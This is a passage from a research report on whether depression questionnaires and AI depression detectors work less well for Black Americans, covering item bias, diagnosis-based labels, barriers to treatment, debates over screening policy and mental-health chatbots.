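Black respondents may have been reporting how others treated them rather than a symptom of depression. Cole recommended removing both items, along with one about crying that women endorsed more than equally depressed men did. *Cultural equivalence in depressive symptoms* identified the same two items, but it does not independently confirm Cole's finding, because its 1,876 White and 464 Black participants came from the same New Haven survey and add up to the same total of 2,340.

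This bias raises Black people's scores, which would lead to false alarms rather than missed cases. It also affects only 6 of the scale's 60 points. Still, a point or two can matter near the threshold of 16, and the women studied by Robinson and colleagues scored close to that threshold on average.

The PHQ-9 has no items about how other people behave, and researchers have found less bias in it. *Using the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 to measure depression* (Huang, Chung and colleagues, 2006) compared 5,053 primary care patients, including 598 African Americans and 2,520 non-Hispanic White people. All nine items formed one main factor in each group. Some items functioned differently between groups, but the groups reported individual symptoms at generally similar rates, and the researchers judged the questionnaire suitable for all of them.

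Researchers reached a similar result using the records of 755,156 patients from eight American healthcare systems. They drew two random samples of 1,000 people from each of seven racial and ethnic groups. Every PHQ-9 item showed a statistically significant difference between groups, but all the differences were too small to matter in practice. But every patient already had a mental health or substance use diagnosis, so the result may not apply to people with unrecognised depression.

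The symptoms that define major depression also seem to work similarly across groups. *Use of item response theory to understand differential functioning* (Uebelacker, Strong and colleagues, 2008) compared how 13,753 English-speaking Americans reported them. Among people with equally severe depression, it found few differences between African Americans and White people or between the other groups compared, and most of these concerned appetite and weight. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) found that the PHQ-9 passed all four steps in the table among 23,182 people in Amsterdam, including 4,428 of African Surinamese and 2,444 of Ghanaian origin.

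All these tests share a weakness, because researchers estimate severity from the same answers they are checking. Suppose Black respondents understate every symptom to a similar degree, perhaps because of stigma about mental illness. Someone whose depression merits a score of 12 might score 9. Researchers would compare this person with less depressed White people who also scored 9 and find that they answered the items alike. The questionnaire would pass the test but still miss the case at a cut-off of 10. Detecting such an error requires clinical interviews.

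### The PHQ-9's original validation sample

The developers of the PHQ-9 compared it with clinical interviews in the late 1990s, but they had few Black patients with depression. They collected questionnaires from 3,000 primary care patients (79% White, 13% African American) and 3,000 women at obstetrics and gynaecology clinics (39% White, 39% Hispanic, 15% African American). A psychologist or psychiatric social worker then interviewed 580 of the primary care patients by telephone, without knowing their scores, and found that 41 had major depression.

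A PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 identified 36 of the 41 patients with depression, and its sensitivity and specificity were both 88%. If the 41 had the same racial mix as the primary care patients overall, about five of them were African American. That is far too few to test how well the PHQ-9 works in African Americans. If it had identified four of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 28% to 99%.

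The interviews also showed that a score of 10 or more corresponds only loosely to major depression. Of the 103 people who scored in that range, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had neither. A developer who used a positive PHQ-9 as the label for major depression would mislabel about two-thirds of the people who screened positive in a sample like this one, even before accounting for any racial differences.

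Gunzler, Dolata and colleagues (2024), in *Using latent variables to improve the management of depression among hemodialysis patients*, tested the PHQ-9 by surveying 1,085 dialysis patients in Ohio, 74.6% of whom were Black, and having a psychiatric nurse practitioner interview 173 of them. A version of the PHQ-9 adjusted for symptoms of kidney disease had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 84%, but was not significantly better than the ordinary version. This is mildly reassuring, but the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 58% to 95%. The figures also combine patients of all races, so they cannot show whether the questionnaire was less accurate for the Black patients.

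### The depression paradox

Much of the suspicion that standard measures miss depression in Black Americans comes from the Black-White depression paradox. On average, Black Americans face more of the stresses that raise the risk of depression, such as poverty and discrimination, than White Americans do, but many surveys find less major depression among them. Not all studies find this pattern, and *More, less, or the same*, a review of studies comparing Black and White adults, describes the literature as divided.

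Columbia University's *Do racial patterns in psychological distress shed light on the Black-White depression* (2017) summarises a systematic review by David Barnes and Lisa Bates, who checked whether Black Americans have lower general psychological distress than White Americans, as they do rates of major depression. Black Americans had higher distress in 42 of the 45 comparisons they found. Barnes and Bates called this a "double paradox", since the low rate of major depression conflicts with both the stress and the distress Black Americans experience, and thought it favoured the view that the low rate is an artefact of measurement.

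In the Nashville study, Black women under more stress were more likely to have depression. Robinson and colleagues combined five measures of stress, including recent life events, trauma and discrimination, into one index. A woman one standard deviation higher on the index had about five times the relative risk of major depression in the past year, compared with never having had it. This leaves unexplained why Black women's overall rate of depression is not higher, given how much stress they face.

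### Possible explanations of the paradox

One explanation is that some diagnostic interviews require more than symptoms for a diagnosis. Two influential American surveys counted people as having major depression only if they had also consulted a professional or said that the symptoms interfered with their lives. Coyne and Marcus (2006), in *Health Disparities in Care for Depression*, tested the effect of such rules using data on 30,801 adults from a national survey, 4,286 of them African American. They compared African Americans with everyone else, most of whom were White, under four definitions of depression.

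| Definition of depression | Rate among White and other adults divided by rate among African Americans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 1.13 | 0.95 to 1.35 |
| Symptoms that interfered "a lot" | 1.29 | 1.01 to 1.65 |
| Symptoms reported to a professional | 1.64 | 1.26 to 2.13 |
| Symptoms with either of these | 1.43 | 1.14 to 1.78 |

When depression was defined by symptoms alone, the racial difference was small enough to be due to chance. It grew when the definition also required care or impairment, because African Americans with symptoms were less likely to report either. Requiring care is especially misleading when measuring unmet need, because it leaves out people with symptoms who never got help. The recent PHQ-8 figures, which count only symptoms and show no racial gap, fit this explanation. But Coyne and Marcus could not tell whether the stricter definitions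 missed African Americans who needed treatment or excluded people whose symptoms were less disabling.

Another possibility is that depression takes a different form in Black Americans, showing up as distress that a diagnostic interview does not count. The item-by-item checks provide some evidence against this, but only for the symptoms the questionnaire asks about.

In Nashville, each extra point of distress on the CES-D was associated with a 13% higher relative risk of major depression in the past year, so a woman who scored 10 points higher had about 3.4 times the risk. The relationship was strong in women aged 36 and over but weak or absent in younger women. If this age difference is real, a high symptom score is a poorer guide to major depression in young Black women than in older ones. But only about 40 of the 328 women had had major depression in the past year, too few to support firm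 conclusions about age groups. The researchers also did not compare Black women with White women.

Living conditions explain at least part of the distress. *Racial differences in the frequency of depressive symptoms among community dwelling elders* (Sachs-Ericsson, Plant and Blazer, 2005) found that, among 4,162 older people, African Americans reported more CES-D symptoms than White people, but the association reversed after adjustment for education and difficulty meeting basic needs. *The Black-White Mental Health Paradox Among Older Adults* (Lauren Brown, 2020) found that, among 6,019 Americans aged 52 and over, Black participants reported more depressive symptoms, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for socioeconomic factors, discrimination, chronic illness and chronic stress. These results suggest that the extra distress is a response to real hardship, not merely an artefact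 of biased items, but it is no less important to treat.

Surveys may also miss the Black Americans who are most depressed. The National Survey of American Life found a lifetime depression rate of 10.4% among African Americans, compared with 17.9% for White Americans. Even if every African American outside the households it covered had been depressed at some point, they would have to make up more than 8% of African American adults to raise the overall rate to the White figure. That is well above the share who live in prisons and other institutions.

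Non-response could matter more, since about 30% of the African Americans invited did not take part. About 35% of these non-respondents would need to have had depression to close the lifetime gap, more than three times the rate among respondents. The past-year gap is much smaller, and a rate of about 9% among non-respondents would close it. Both calculations assume that White non-respondents had the same rates of depression as White respondents. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lifetime gap, but it could plausibly explain the past-year gap.

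The low rates could also be real, because Black Americans may have strengths that protect them from depression. An analysis of 1,186 Black and White adults in the Nashville survey found that Black participants had higher self-esteem, more family support and stronger religious involvement. Self-esteem explained the largest part of the racial difference in symptoms. But the survey questioned people only once, and low self-esteem can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause. The PHQ-9 itself includes an item on feeling like a failure. The self-esteem scores may therefore partly measure the absence of depression rather than protection from it. *An Intersectional Approach to Testing Explanations of the Black-White Mental Health Paradox* also notes that few proposed explanations have empirical support.

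The explanations could all be partly true, and researchers have not established how much each contributes. *Evaluating hypothesized explanations for the Black-white depression paradox* (2021) describes the paradox as unexplained after more than a decade of research. For a developer, a lower rate of positive labels among Black Americans would be correct if it came from resilience, but a bias to remove if it came from mismeasurement. The best-supported step is to count symptoms without also requiring impairment or care, because Coyne and Marcus measured the effect of that choice directly.

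### Diagnoses as labels

A person with depression gets a diagnosis on record only if they reach a clinician and describe their symptoms, and the clinician recognises the depression and records it. Black adults with a major depressive episode are less likely than White adults with one to receive treatment, so they are probably also less likely to have a diagnosis on record. Robinson and colleagues argue that Black women often go undiagnosed or misdiagnosed because others see them as "Strong Black Women" and do not offer them the care they need.

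The Twitter collections described earlier have the same weakness, because depressed users who had never been diagnosed could be counted as controls. If this happened more often to Black users, it could partly explain why the accuracy gap persisted after researchers balanced the training data by race.

Doctors may also diagnose the wrong illness. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Black patients in the United States receive schizophrenia diagnoses at two to four times the rate of White patients. Some researchers attribute part of this difference to clinicians who interpret the same symptoms differently depending on a patient's race and diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients who have depression or another mood disorder.

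Valentine and her co-authors examined the records of 29,005 patients at a large medical centre, all diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder, depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety or trauma. They used a language model to find negative sentences in each patient's first psychiatric note from the emergency department. Patients whose notes had a higher share of negative sentences had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and accounting for that share weakened the association between race and diagnosis. Black men with many negative sentences in their notes had the highest odds.

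The negative language that the researchers treat as a sign of clinicians' bias may have other causes. Their definition includes remarks about poor insight, judgement and self-care, all of which can be real features of schizophrenia, so a fair clinician might write more negative sentences about someone who has it. The study also had no independent diagnoses, so it could not establish how many of the recorded ones were wrong. That would require clinicians to reassess patients without knowing their race or original diagnosis.

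Misdiagnosis would remove depressed Black patients from a detector's depressed group and could also add them to its control group. If the developer uses everyone without a depression diagnosis as a control, a depressed Black patient diagnosed with schizophrenia instead counts as not depressed. The detector then learns to treat that patient's symptoms and wording as evidence against depression.

### An example of a faithful but biased detector

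A detector can match its labels perfectly and still be wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose 15% of both White and Black patients are depressed, but clinicians have recorded a diagnosis for 70% of the depressed White patients and only 45% of the depressed Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Depressed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Depressed, with a diagnosis on record | 1,050 | 675 |
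| Depressed, with no diagnosis on record | 450 | 825 |
| Average risk predicted from the records | 10.5% | 6.75% |

A detector trained on these records would estimate an average risk of 10.5% for White patients and 6.75% for Black patients. These estimates would understate the true risk by 30% for White patients and 55% for Black patients. Developers would miss the error if they checked calibration against the records, because the estimates would match the records perfectly in both groups. If a clinic offered assessments to the patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would get fewer than their share.

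Better sampling would not help. With 500 randomly chosen Black patients, the developers would estimate the recorded rate as 6.75%, give or take 2.2 percentage points. A sample of 50,000 would narrow the margin to 0.2 points but leave the estimate at less than half the true rate.

A subgroup test that relied on the same records could also give false reassurance. Suppose the detector catches 80% of depressed patients who have a diagnosis but only 50% of those who do not, because their symptoms are less typical. Its sensitivity measured against the records is 80% in both groups, but its true sensitivity is 71% for White patients and 63.5% for Black patients, because a larger share of Black patients' cases is unrecorded. When the detector caught an unrecorded case, the test would count it as a false alarm.

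Researchers cannot tell from the records alone why the figure for Black patients is lower. The same 6.75% would appear if clinicians recorded 70% of cases in both groups and only 9.6% of Black patients were depressed. The lower figure would then partly reflect a real difference in depression, as the resilience explanation of the paradox would predict. To test this, researchers would have to interview a random sample of Black and White patients, including those with no diagnosis. They would also need to record symptoms separately from impairment and care, or the interviews could introduce the difference that Coyne and Marcus found.

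## The case that access to treatment matters most

Even a screening tool trained on accurate labels from a representative sample only identifies people who need a fuller assessment. Those who put treatment first argue that more patients are lost after screening, when nobody follows up a positive result or the patient cannot get care. They cite federal figures showing that more than a third of Black adults with a major depressive episode in 2023 received no treatment that year. A better tool could help only those whose depression no doctor had noticed, and the figures do not separate them from people who were diagnosed but not treated.

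### The chain from screening to treatment

Screening helps a depressed person only if several steps all succeed. A clinic has to screen the person, the tool has to flag them, and a clinician has to assess them and recognise the depression. The person then has to start treatment and complete it. The share of depressed people who complete every step is the product of the shares at each step. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 depressed people.

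| Step | Share who pass it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic screens them | 90% | 900 |
| The tool flags them | 80% | 720 |
| A clinician assesses them and recognises depression | 50% | 360 |
| They start treatment | 75% | 270 |
| They complete it | 60% | 162 |

Only 16% complete treatment, even though most people pass at nearly every step. A perfect screening tool would raise the number who complete treatment from 162 to about 203. With the same tool, the number would rise to 259 if clinicians recognised 80% of flagged cases instead of 50%. Recognition by clinicians has more room for improvement than the tool because it is the weakest step.

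A biased tool would still do harm even if treatment improved. If the tool caught only 60% of depressed Black patients, about 122 in 1,000 would complete treatment, a quarter fewer than with the 80% tool. Improving the later steps equally for everyone would help more people in both groups, but Black patients' completion rate would still be a quarter lower than White patients'. Small losses also compound, so if Black patients were 10% less likely than White patients to pass each of the five steps, the share completing all five would be 41% lower.

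*Disparities in Depressive Symptoms and Antidepressant Treatment*, a study of Americans living with HIV, found that 38% to 49% of people in each racial and ethnic group had a reason to receive antidepressants. Only 23% of Black and 25% of White participants both had such a reason and received them, and only 12% of Black and 10% of White participants received treatment that met the study's evidence-based standard. In that sample, most of the drop from having a reason for treatment to receiving evidence-based treatment was common to Black and White patients.

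### Who gets screened

In 2012 and 2013, doctors screened for depression at only 4.2% of visits, and screened Black patients half as often as White patients, according to national data cited by Garcia, Hinton and colleagues (2022) in *Equitability of Depression Screening After Implementation of General Adult Screening in Primary Care*. Garcia and colleagues studied what happened when a large San Francisco health system began screening all its adult primary care patients in late 2017.

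| Share of eligible patients screened | Late 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 37.5% | 69.2% | 89.3% |
| White patients | 41.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% |

Medical assistants gave patients the PHQ-2 once a year. A team checked the screening rates by race, age, sex and language, retrained staff and added a reminder to the electronic record. The gap in screening rates between Black and White patients closed within about two years, so this step toward treatment seems fairly easy to fix where a health system makes the effort.

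However, the San Francisco system is a favourable setting, because most of its patients had insurance and the study included only people who came in for a visit. The study also did not follow patients beyond the screening. *Telemedicine and Depression Screening After the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covered 57,301 visits in 2020 and 2021, also found no racial difference in screening. But patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to be screened than patients with private insurance.

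According to *Improving Depression Management in Primary Care*, only 9.1% of American primary care visits in 2019 included depression screening. That figure understates the share of patients screened, since someone screened once a year may make several visits. Federally funded health centres reported a rate of 73.7% in 2024, up from 64.2% in 2020, on a measure that combines screening with a follow-up plan.

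### After a positive screen

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US military, has required yearly depression screening for more than two decades, so its records show what happens once screening is routine. *Electronic Population-Based Depression Detection and Management Through Universal Screening* (Leung, Chu and colleagues, 2022) examined 82 of its clinics from 2015 to 2019 and identified 33,694 patients who scored 3 or more on the PHQ-2 and were not already receiving mental health care. The percentages below are shares of the patients who screened positive.

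| | Black veterans | White veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Screened positive | 4,677 | 16,900 |
| Clinician detected depression within a year | 2,340 (50%) | 7,090 (42%) |
| Received at least minimal treatment | 1,818 (39%) | 5,435 (32%) |

Leung and her co-authors counted depression as detected if a clinician recorded a diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant. They defined minimal treatment as 60 days of antidepressants, three psychotherapy visits or four visits to a mental health specialist. Clinicians did not detect depression in more than half of the patients who screened positive, but some of those patients were probably false positives whom clinicians were right not to treat.

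Black veterans did at least as well as White veterans at each step. After adjustment for other characteristics, they had somewhat higher odds of prompt follow-up (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.34) and similar odds of treatment. This is some of the better evidence for putting access first, because these clinics have psychologists, psychiatrists and nurses working alongside the primary care doctors. But about 90% of the patients were men, and the study included only those who returned to the same clinic, so it left out some of the people most likely to go without care.

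*Predictive modeling of initiation and delayed mental health contact for depression* reports a similar pattern for starting treatment among 127,423 patients, again mostly men, who had just received a first diagnosis. About 86% of the Black patients and 85% of the White patients began treatment. The study included only diagnosed patients, so it leaves out people whose depression doctors missed.

The losses were larger in an ordinary primary care population. *Using the Electronic Medical Record to Examine Racial and Ethnic Differences* analysed the 2007 records of 85,790 patients. Doctors had diagnosed depression in 7.55% of African Americans and 11.36% of White patients. Among those diagnosed, 54% of African Americans and 63% of White patients had an antidepressant prescription. Multiplying these rates shows that about 4.1% of all African American patients and 7.2% of all White patients had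 both a diagnosis and a prescription.

Part of that difference may reflect less depression among the African American patients. But their diagnosis rate was about a third lower, while in the National Survey of American Life the past-year rate of depression was only about 14% lower among African Americans than among White adults. Although these figures come from different groups of people in different years, they suggest that doctors were missing more of the African American cases.

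The difference in antidepressant use persisted in a 2020 survey of people who said a doctor had diagnosed them with depression. *Factors associated with patient activation among individuals with depression* reports that 54.9% of the Black respondents and 62.1% of the White respondents were taking medication for it. *A cluster randomized trial of standard quality improvement versus patient-centered interventions*, a protocol for a trial among African American patients, says that earlier research found a gap in starting antidepressants, but not in starting counselling or in the adequacy of either treatment once begun. Leung and colleagues also found that Black veterans received less antidepressant treatment but saw mental health specialists more often. Comparing prescriptions alone will therefore exaggerate the gap in care.

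### Cost, staffing and mistrust

Cost is an obvious reason people drop out after a diagnosis. In the 2020 survey, 30% of Black respondents had household incomes below $25,000, compared with 18% of White respondents. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) also notes, in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), that treatment costs and lack of insurance tend to affect Black people more than White people. Its recommendation requires most insurers to cover screening at no charge to the patient, but that requirement does not pay for months of therapy afterwards.

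The trial protocol cites studies in which differences in education, income and insurance did not fully explain the racial gap in depression care. It also reports that primary care doctors discuss depression less often with African American patients and do less to build rapport with them. This could lead doctors to recognise and treat fewer cases, and expanding insurance would not change how they conduct appointments.

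Clinics also cannot easily add the staff to follow up every positive result. Doctors and nurses without specialist mental health training write 79% of antidepressant prescriptions in the United States, according to *Improving Depression Management in Primary Care*, and they must fit this work into short general appointments. Even in the veterans' clinics, which have mental health teams, only 32% of patients with detected depression had the recommended three follow-up visits within 84 days.

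Mistrust of doctors, which researchers often list as another barrier, does not have a straightforward effect. Pederson, Azman and colleagues (2025), in *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust and mental health*, surveyed 1,042 Black adults online and divided them into four groups by level of mistrust. Compared with the least mistrustful group, the two middle groups were 40% and 50% more willing to see a professional about a personal or emotional problem, and the most mistrustful group was 23% more willing. If mistrust simply kept people away, willingness should have fallen from each group to the next.

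Depression may explain some of this, since people with more symptoms were more willing to seek help and the least mistrustful group had the fewest symptoms. The sample is also unusual, as Pederson and her co-authors recruited through social media and community organisations, and three of the four groups had average PHQ-9 scores above the cut-off of 10. They also asked people whether they would seek help but did not measure whether they did.

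The Black women surveyed by McCall and colleagues generally had favourable views of seeking mental health care and were comfortable receiving it by voice or video call. Nearly all of them had insurance, so the survey provides little evidence about people who cannot pay. Even so, both surveys make it harder to attribute the treatment gap to a general unwillingness among Black Americans to seek help.

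### The dispute over routine screening

Expert panels disagree about whether screening everyone for depression improves health. In 2023, the USPSTF gave screening of all adults a B grade, concluding with moderate certainty that the benefit is moderate. It relied on 17 trials with 18,437 participants. After about six months, the odds of depression or serious symptoms were 40% lower in groups that received a screening programme (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.73), but average symptom scores did not clearly improve.

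Those trials do not isolate the effect of screening. Only four had an unscreened comparison group. In the others, researchers screened everyone but gave the results only to the intervention group's clinicians. Most of the programmes also included extra help with managing care, so the benefit may have come partly or mainly from that help. The USPSTF says that clinics need adequate staff and systems to diagnose and treat the people they identify. It also calls for more research on the effect of screening among Black Americans and the accuracy of different tools for them.

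Canada's equivalent panel reviewed a much narrower set of trials and reached the opposite conclusion. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) makes a strong recommendation against using questionnaires with a cut-off to screen all adults. One trial provided moderate-certainty evidence that screening has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and the evidence from two others was very uncertain. The panel recommends against a service when it would certainly require substantial resources and has no demonstrated benefit. It was also concerned that screening would draw scarce staff away from people already known to need care.

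The UK's panel has not recommended screening either. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026) gives the reasons for its 2020 decision:

- The test would wrongly identify many people as depressed.
- It was uncertain whether screening would reduce the harm depression does.
- Nobody knew whether treating mild depression prevents severe depression later.
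- It was unclear how well British services identified and managed depression.

A 2026 search for newer evidence found three studies of whether screening reduces illness or death. In the one study of the general population, people who had been screened had a slightly lower risk of psychiatric hospitalisation but no fewer suicides. The other two studies, in specific groups of patients, found little or no difference in quality of life. The reviewers concluded that the new evidence was too limited to justify a fuller review, and the committee consulted on that conclusion until 3 August 2026.

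The Canadian recommendation excludes patients whose doctors suspect depression. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* describes official guidance in England that asks doctors to stay alert to depression, especially in patients who have had it before or have a disabling physical illness. Both approaches depend on doctors noticing depression, which is a concern if they notice it less often in Black patients.

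The American and Canadian panels have both been disrupted. The Public Health Agency of Canada announced a temporary pause in its panel's work in March 2025 but allowed finished guidelines to be published. In the United States, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named eight new members to the 16-member panel in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that in November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. The agenda included a draft on depression around pregnancy and birth, but not the 2023 recommendation on screening adults.

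### Spending on treatment before detection

The case for putting treatment first is stronger where fewer flagged people get care. In Taiwan, *Effectiveness of health checkup with depression screening on depression treatment and outcomes* found that only 10.8% of people who screened positive received treatment. The researchers thought this partly explained why screening had only a small effect on psychiatric hospitalisation. At that treatment rate, a more sensitive tool would mostly identify more people who then go untreated.

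When a clinic is short of staff, a more sensitive cut-off can reduce the number of depressed patients it assesses. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 Black patients, 100 of them depressed, and can assess only 100 people. With a high cut-off, its screening tool has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 50 depressed patients and 45 others, and the clinic can assess them all. With a lower cut-off, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 85%, so the tool flags 80 depressed patients and 135 others. If the clinic assesses 100 of these 215 people at random, it will see about 37 depressed patients, compared with 50 under the high cut-off.

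The clinic could avoid that loss by assessing the highest scorers first, but it would still find hardly any more cases than with the high cut-off. It would gain more by hiring staff, which supports spending on treatment before lowering cut-offs. Accuracy still matters, though. With a better tool that flagged 80 depressed patients and only 18 others, the clinic could assess everyone flagged within the same 100 assessments and find 30 more cases.

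### The cost of a missed case

Poor access to treatment is also a reason to test a screening tool on Black patients before release. If the tool misses someone's depression, a doctor may still notice it, a relative may urge them to get help, or they may ask for help themselves. A person without a regular doctor has fewer of these chances, so the tool's error is more likely to go uncorrected.

Suppose a tool has sensitivity *s*, and other routes find a share *r* of the people it misses. The share of depressed people who remain unfound is

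(1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*).

| | Other routes find 60% of missed cases | Other routes find 30% of missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tool catches 80% | 8% unfound | 14% unfound |
| Tool catches 50% | 20% unfound | 35% unfound |

When the tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, an extra 12% of depressed people go undetected if the other routes to detection work well, and an extra 21% if they work badly. The same flaw in the tool therefore adds nearly twice as many undetected cases where access is poor. If a group has both the less accurate tool and the weaker alternatives, 35% of its cases go undetected, compared with 8% in a group with neither disadvantage.

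The table uses the same *r* for every level of sensitivity, which assumes that the tool and the other routes miss people independently. In practice they may miss the same people. For example, a patient who reports exhaustion but not sadness could get a low score from the tool and also be missed by a doctor. If other routes found only 15% of the people missed by the tool with 50% sensitivity, the share left unfound would be 42.5%. If doctors were instead particularly good at noticing the cases that the tool misses, the share left unfound would be smaller than the table shows.

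The evidence that *r* is lower for Black people, including the 2007 primary care records, is indirect. In Britain, *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* combined self-reports, a diagnostic questionnaire and medical records, and identified a history of depression in 15.1% of Black participants and 24.1% of White participants. The differences in both sources could partly reflect lower rates of depression among Black people. Measuring *r* directly would mean interviewing people a tool had missed, then following those with depression to see how many were later identified.

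Detecting depression helps only if treatment follows. Suppose developers raise a tool's sensitivity from 50% to 80%. If 60% of the people a tool misses are found in other ways, and 80% of newly found people get treatment, the improvement gets 96 more people treated per 1,000 with depression. If only 30% are found in other ways, the figure rises to 168. But if poor access also cuts the treatment rate to 40%, the figure falls to 84. Poor access makes a missed case more harmful only when the increase in people not found in other ways outweighs the drop in treatment.

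The case for testing a screening tool before relying on it is strong in places like the veterans' clinics, where a Black patient who is identified is about as likely as a White patient to get treatment. It is weaker where almost nobody who screens positive receives care. In both settings, the argument is a reason to check whether a tool is less sensitive in Black patients, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is.

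A developer who finds low sensitivity may lower the cut-off, but the extra false positives have drawbacks too. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care estimated that screening 100 patients with the PHQ-9 at the usual cut-off would produce 9 true positives, 2 missed cases and 13 false positives, assuming that 11% of patients are depressed (table of reviewers' comments, 2025). The draft described false positives as patients sent for further psychiatric evaluation, but one reviewer objected that Canadian family doctors would not refer the vast majority of patients for this.

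If a doctor treats a patient for depression after a false positive, without a careful assessment, the patient faces the risks of treatment with little prospect of benefit. In the studies the USPSTF reviewed, 0.7% of adults taking newer antidepressants attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those taking a placebo. The risk is small, but screening covers millions of people who did not come to a doctor for help with depression. Measuring only sensitivity would miss this harm, so a subgroup test has to measure specificity among Black patients too.

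## The case for releasing tools and checking them in use

Measuring a tool's sensitivity and specificity among Black patients takes time because researchers have to find and interview enough depressed Black people. Developers could release the tool while that work continues and correct it as results come in. The argument for early release is that waiting also harms people, especially those who already get the least care.

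### An imperfect tool compared with none

Supporters of early release compare a tool with current care, in which many clinics screen few of their patients and doctors make biased judgements of their own. Suppose doctors already notice 400 of every 1,000 depressed patients, Black or White, and a new tool detects 80% of depressed White patients but only 50% of depressed Black patients. If the tool and the doctors miss people independently, the tool will find 300 of the 600 depressed Black patients whom doctors overlook, bringing the total to 700. Among White patients the total will rise to 880. Release would greatly increase the number of depressed Black patients found, but it would also create a gap of 180 per 1,000 between the groups where there had been none.

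The calculation assumes that doctors stay as alert as before, but a low score might reassure them. If they stopped looking for depression in anyone the tool did not flag, the total for Black patients would be 500, still better than 400. But in a clinic where doctors already noticed 600, the same tool would reduce the total to 500. An imperfect tool is therefore more likely to help where it adds to doctors' judgement, or where patients receive little care that it could displace.

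Ordinary use also reaches small groups faster than most studies do. A tool used on 50,000 American adults a year would reach about 6,500 Black adults, of whom roughly 520 would score above the PHQ-8 cut-off at the rate in the 2022 federal survey. However, developers cannot measure the tool's sensitivity from these results unless someone establishes which patients are depressed. They can also collect such data without releasing the tool, if a clinic runs it in the background and hides the results from doctors while researchers interview the patients.

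Support for early release usually comes with conditions. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, reports survey researcher Hao Yu's view that AI's popularity may help make up for the shortage of clinicians, provided its advice is sound. A subgroup test is one way to check this for Black users. *Promise or Peril?*, which reports on workshops with 18 Black adults, describes cautious optimism about AI in health care, including the hope that a second opinion from software could make an unjust system fairer. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens*, a review of digital mental health tools, is more cautious and calls for careful attention to how inequities arise, from data collection to use in clinics, before AI systems are widely adopted there.

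### A self-referral chatbot in England

The best evidence that a digital tool can widen access comes from NHS Talking Therapies, a free public service in England that treats depression and anxiety. People can refer themselves without first seeing a doctor. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, studied 129,400 patients at 28 of these services. Half of the services had added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites, and the rest used methods such as ordinary web forms.

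The chatbot asks for the contact, eligibility and demographic details that a referral requires. As its developers explain in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, it also gives people the PHQ-9, an anxiety questionnaire and a scale of how well they are coping with work and social life. It attaches the answers to the referral, so the service has these scores from the start, earlier than services usually collect them.

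Referrals rose by 15% over three months at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. Referrals at the chatbot services rose by 29% among ethnic minority patients overall, by 40% among Black patients and by 39% among Asian patients. Habicht and colleagues also used software to analyse written feedback from 42,332 people. They suggest that some people found it easier to refer themselves without talking to a human, and that the questions helped some realise they needed treatment.

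The researchers did not assign the chatbot to services at random, so the services that adopted it may also have been trying harder to reach new patients in other ways. If both sets of services would otherwise have grown equally, the chatbot increased total referrals by about 8% (1.15/1.06 ≈ 1.08). Some of the 40% rise among Black patients might also have happened without it. All six researchers listed Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, as an affiliation in an earlier version of the paper. An independent trial would therefore be useful, but the result is based on too many referrals to dismiss because of that affiliation.

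More importantly, the study measured access rather than accuracy. The chatbot mainly helps people who have already come to a therapy service's website, and the researchers counted how many of them referred themselves. Such a tool could bring in more Black patients even if its questionnaire were less sensitive for them. But when a detector is used to decide who gets an assessment, people with low scores may never reach a clinician.

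The result may also not hold in the United States, which has no national equivalent of Talking Therapies. An American who completes a similar referral may still face a bill or find no therapist available. Black people in England also differ from Black Americans in their family histories and experiences of health care.

American evidence on reaching people outside treatment is much more limited. Popowski, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults*, recruited 25 Black adults who had experienced depression or anxiety but were not in treatment, 15 of whom had never seen a mental health professional. The participants tried an automated text-messaging programme for 18 days, and 23 considered texting a convenient way to learn coping techniques. But 22 had answered social media advertisements for the study and 20 were women, so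 the finding is weak evidence of how Black Americans in general would respond.

### Black Americans' use of AI for mental health

Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots about their mental health, whether or not anyone has tested the answers by race. The health research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 about their use of AI in the past year.

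| | Used AI for mental health information or advice |
|---|---|
| Black adults | 21% |
| Hispanic adults | 19% |
| White adults | 12% |
| Uninsured adults | 30% |
| Insured adults | 14% |

KFF found no racial difference in the use of AI for physical health, so the gap does not simply reflect greater use of AI in general. Among people of all races who used AI for physical or mental health advice, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These figures fit the argument that AI fills gaps in care, but KFF did not report them separately for Black adults. About 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. A chatbot used this way does much the same job as a screening tool but has no published sensitivity or cut-off.

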